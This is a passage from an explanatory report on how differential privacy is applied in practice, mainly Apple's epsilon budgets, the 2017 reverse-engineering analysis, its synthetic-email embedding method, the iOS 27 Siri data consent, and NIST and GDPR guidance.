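For example, with two hash functions, two strings can differ in up to four bits. If each stored bit is correct with probability 3/4, each differing bit can change the odds by a factor of 3, for a total factor of 81 and an epsilon of 4.4. This limit covers any number of reports about the same string, since every report is post-processing of the stored row. If the string changes, the device has to store a new row, and the epsilons add up.

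The server decodes the bits by comparing them with a dictionary of candidate strings, so it can count only the strings in that dictionary. The 2015 paper extends the method to strings that aren't in the dictionary.

### Apple's word and emoji statistics

Apple announced its own system in June 2016 and launched it with macOS Sierra and iOS 10. It applies to people who agree to share analytics data. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, from the time of iOS 11, gives an epsilon for each "donation", or item sent, and a daily limit on donations. The last column is the product of the two.

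| Data | Epsilon per donation | Donations per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words typed (QuickType) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Lookup Hints (search suggestions) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Types of health data edited | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Videos that users want to play automatically | 4 | 2 | 8 |

If each limit applies separately, someone who uses all these features can reach a total epsilon of 38 in a day and more than 1,100 in a month. Apple's guarantee covers each item, not each person. Apple acknowledges that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about them, and says it limits donations for this reason. It also says it attaches no identifiers to donations, doesn't store IP addresses and deletes the data within 18 months.

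By itself, the per-item guarantee at epsilon 4 still means that an observer choosing between two equally likely emoji can be right at most 98% of the time. The average over many users is accurate. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the company's teams see only items whose counts pass a threshold.

### The 2017 analysis of Apple's software

Apple did not publish the system's epsilon values at launch. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked them out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by reading the software's configuration files, tracing the code as it ran, and changing settings to see the effect on its reports.

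The files set a privacy parameter of 1 or 2 for each item, within the range researchers commonly use. But each day the software allowed 2 new words at 2 each, 10 "deep links" into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search at 1, for a total of 16. The allowance renewed daily with no lifetime limit, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days.

Unused allowance carried over. In one example, a user types no emoji for 20 days and then types two emoji in each of ten languages. The device sends ten that day and the other ten the next, so the privacy loss is 10 on each day, although the allowance grows by only 1 a day.

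The figure of 16 is what the settings permitted. Deep links didn't seem to work on the Mac yet, so the real maximum there was 6 a day, and on iOS 10.1.1 it was 14. In a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily privacy loss was at least 29 higher than before. Tang, Korolova and colleagues objected mainly that Apple could make such changes without anyone's knowledge, and they asked the company to publish its parameters and let users adjust them.

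Apple's overview gives an epsilon of 4 for an emoji, whereas the outside analysis found 2 in the iOS 11 test version. Both values probably correspond to the same noise. The device hashes the emoji to one position in a row of bits, sets that bit to 1, leaves the others at 0, and flips each bit with some probability. The rows for two different emoji differ in two bits. If the flip probability is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, each of those bits can change the odds by a factor of e², which is an epsilon of 2. Together they can change the odds by e⁴, which is an epsilon of 4. The emoji records printed in the 2017 paper support this, since about 12% of their bits are 1.

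On this reading, Apple's overview has the right epsilon but the wrong formula for the probability of flipping a bit, 1/(1 + e^ε). With an epsilon of 4, that formula would flip only 1.8% of the bits and make the true epsilon 8. The outside analysis would also need correcting, because the Mac software used the same kind of row for new words and deep links. Counting both bits raises the permitted daily total from 16 to about 30.

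With 12% of bits flipped, an observer who knows that the emoji was one of two would guess correctly 88% of the time, well below the 98% that the guarantee allows.

The analysis also found that the noise did not cover the feature and language named in each report. These showed which features someone used and perhaps where they lived. The researchers could check the settings but found it difficult to verify from compiled code that the algorithms were correct.

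### Adding a second layer

Apple later worked on a harder task, learning what people photograph at popular places for its Photos app. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* reports that the company started with local differential privacy, but the method needed so much noise that only the strongest signal was visible.

The replacement still adds some noise on the device. The phone picks one pair of place and category, such as "Central Park" and "person", marks it in a long row of bits and flips some of them. It then splits the noisy row into shares for two servers, which combine only the group totals, as in the synthetic-text method described earlier. Apple used groups of 150,000 devices and counted 4.5 million such pairs.

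Because nobody sees a single phone's row, a given amount of noise provides a stronger guarantee. If the two servers pool their keys, however, only the weaker local guarantee remains.

Apple notes that outsiders could verify its local system by reverse-engineering the code, as researchers did in the 2017 analysis. Verification is harder when part of the protection happens on a server.

### Choosing among synthetic emails

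In 2025, Apple described a use of text embeddings in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. It wanted to know what people's emails are typically about, to improve features such as email summaries, without collecting the emails. The method has five steps:

1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
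2. Apple computes an embedding of each message and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics.
3. Each device embeds a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic embedding closest to them.
4. The device sends a randomised signal that indicates its choice.
5. Apple counts which synthetic messages devices choose most often. It can then write variations, for example replacing tennis with soccer, and repeat the process.

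The device adds noise to its choice and never sends the embedding of the real email. The embeddings that are transmitted represent messages Apple wrote, so inverting them would reveal nothing about the user.

Randomising a choice also adds the same amount of noise whether the embeddings have 768 numbers or 7,680. Suppose there are 1,000 synthetic messages and each device uses randomised response at epsilon 4. A device then reports its real choice 5.2% of the time and each of the others about 0.1% of the time. With 100,000 devices, a message that no device chose gets about 95 reports, with a standard deviation of about 10. A message that 1% of devices chose gets about 146, so it stands out.

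Apple's article doesn't give the value of epsilon, the number of synthetic messages each device compares or the number of rounds each device can join. The number of rounds matters because the epsilons of repeated rounds about the same emails add up. The article explains the design, but an outsider can't calculate the guarantee from it, let alone how much a real attacker would learn.

In Private Evolution, a similar published method, each private record votes for the nearest synthetic candidate, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the vote totals before choosing candidates for the next round (*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, 2026). Changing one record moves one vote from one candidate to another, so the L2 sensitivity is √2. At epsilon 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the noise for one round has a standard deviation of only about 5 votes. The method uses the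 central model, so someone has to see the true votes unless a protocol hides them.

Apple used the same approach for Genmoji, a feature that draws emoji from a written description. Apple asks devices whether they have seen a certain fragment of text, and the devices send back noisy answers. Apple says hundreds of people must use the same term before it becomes visible.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Apple (2026) still said that it did not use its users' private personal data or interactions to train its foundation models. It reserved the right to learn about aggregated trends from people who share analytics, using "privacy-preserving techniques" that it did not specify.

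iOS 27 added a second route. As Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, reports, people who turn on Siri AI now see a screen asking whether Apple may collect their text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate. According to Miller's article, which Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes, Apple already collected this kind of data from people who agreed. The change is that it may now train its foundation models on it.

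MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* reports that at the end of August Apple amended its promise never to train on private data, adding an exception for users who explicitly choose to help. When asking for consent, Apple says that it won't link the data to the user's account and will take steps to remove personal details. MacTechNews criticised the design of the consent screen, which highlights the button for agreeing and labels the other one "not now".

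Removing the account and some personal details doesn't provide differential privacy, and the re-identification experiments described earlier show how often the remaining text identifies its author. The analytics route and the new one can run at the same time on the same phone. A small epsilon on the analytics route would not protect an email dictated to Siri and shared through the new one.

### Where noisy embeddings would fit

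None of these systems sends a noisy embedding of a user's own text. That fits the calculations in earlier sections, because noise reduces the accuracy of a count much less than that of a 768-number vector.

Apple uses other protections when a person wants an answer about a particular message. According to its Apple Intelligence privacy notice of September 2026, a device may send a request to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that processes the content and doesn't keep it. For some searches, the device uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic protocol that fetches an item from a database without revealing which one. Neither method distorts the content, so the answers stay accurate, but both rely on security engineering and cryptography, which could fail in ways that noise on the device would not. Apple may still record a request's approximate size, the feature it came from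 and the time it took.

This is weak evidence about other products. Google and Apple publish more about their systems than most companies do, and even Apple's early parameters became public only because researchers reverse-engineered the software. A smaller company could be adding noise to embeddings without saying so. Its system would raise the same questions as the research methods, starting with the unit of protection and how the code bounds sensitivity.

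Despite these examples, noisy embeddings may still be useful, since a service that trains on millions of users' vectors could tolerate a lot of noise. But Apple's designs suggest that a company with that many users can often get what it needs from counts instead.

### Official guidance

In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST published the final version of its guidelines on differential privacy, by Joseph Near, David Darais and two NIST colleagues. An October 2023 executive order on AI had required NIST to produce them. NIST says the guidelines should help organisations judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that software makes re-identification impossible.

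No epsilon above zero supports that promise, as the earlier calculation for 10,000 candidates showed, so a buyer should ask for the epsilon, its unit and its delta.

Near and Darais arrange the factors to consider as a pyramid. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the draft version, in which epsilon, the strength of the guarantee, is at the top. The middle covers the algorithms and whether the software implements them correctly. The base covers the exposure of the data, including who can access it, how the organisation collects it and whom users have to trust.

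The failures described in earlier sections can be sorted by the same levels. An epsilon of 21,000 is a problem at the top of the pyramid, ADePT's use of the wrong norm is a problem in the middle, and a server that keeps the raw text in a log file is a problem at the base. A fault at either of the lower levels makes even a small epsilon meaningless.

The draft also lists "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. Near and Darais put "Setting and Interpreting ε" first among them when they presented the draft in 2023.

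Epsilon alone doesn't determine whether a noisy embedding is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which sets no threshold for it. The regulation covers any information about a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A noisy vector stored under a customer's account is therefore personal data at any epsilon, because the account identifies the customer. For a vector with no account attached, the answer would depend on the noise, the other fields in the record and the attacks available. Noise of 0.01 per entry would be hard to defend as anonymisation, since DAEI recovers much of the original text despite it. These conclusions are inferences from the regulation's wording, not official rulings.

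### What people make of it

Most people who agree to share data will never see an epsilon, and descriptions in words can mislead them. *Models Matter* concludes that existing explanations of differential privacy fail to give people accurate expectations, because the right expectations depend on whether the system is local or central. The same phrase on a consent screen could describe either kind of system, although only a central one holds everyone's raw data. The paper also presents and tests separate explanations for each.

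At a 2024 workshop held by Apple, Rachel Cummings of Columbia University described research on what users expect from differential privacy, including a comparison of three ways to explain epsilon. She warned that the way organisations describe a guarantee can lead users to expect something different from what they get.

Other surveys show people the privatised text itself. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, surveyed 721 laypeople around the world. They varied the scenario, how sensitive the data was, the method that rewrote the text and the reason for collecting it. All four affected people's choices, but participants were especially influenced by whether the output was coherent and still useful.

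In the TeDA audit, the text rewriting methods that kept the most meaning also had the highest measured privacy loss, so someone who prefers the more readable version may be choosing the one that protects their privacy least.

*Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) reports a newer survey with 294 participants. Each question showed an original text and three privatised versions made by the same method at the same epsilon. Participants chose the most acceptable version based on how well it kept the meaning, how private it seemed and how easy it was to understand. The researchers left "private" undefined because they wanted people's natural judgement.

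All three versions came from the same method at the same epsilon, so they had the same formal guarantee, and participants could only judge how private each text looked. Their judgments are useful because people won't use a tool whose output makes them uncomfortable. But these judgments don't measure what an attacker could recover, and people are probably better at spotting a name than a writing style.

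Letting users make this choice in a real product would weaken the privacy guarantee. They know the original text when they choose, so the choice isn't post-processing. Suppose a device answers a yes/no question three times by randomised response at epsilon 1, and the user sends the true answer if it appears at least once. The answer sent is then true 98% of the time instead of 73%, and epsilon rises to 3.9, which is more than the total of 3 for sending all three answers. A developer can avoid this by using surveys like this one to improve the rewriting model in advance, then releasing the first rewrite it produces.
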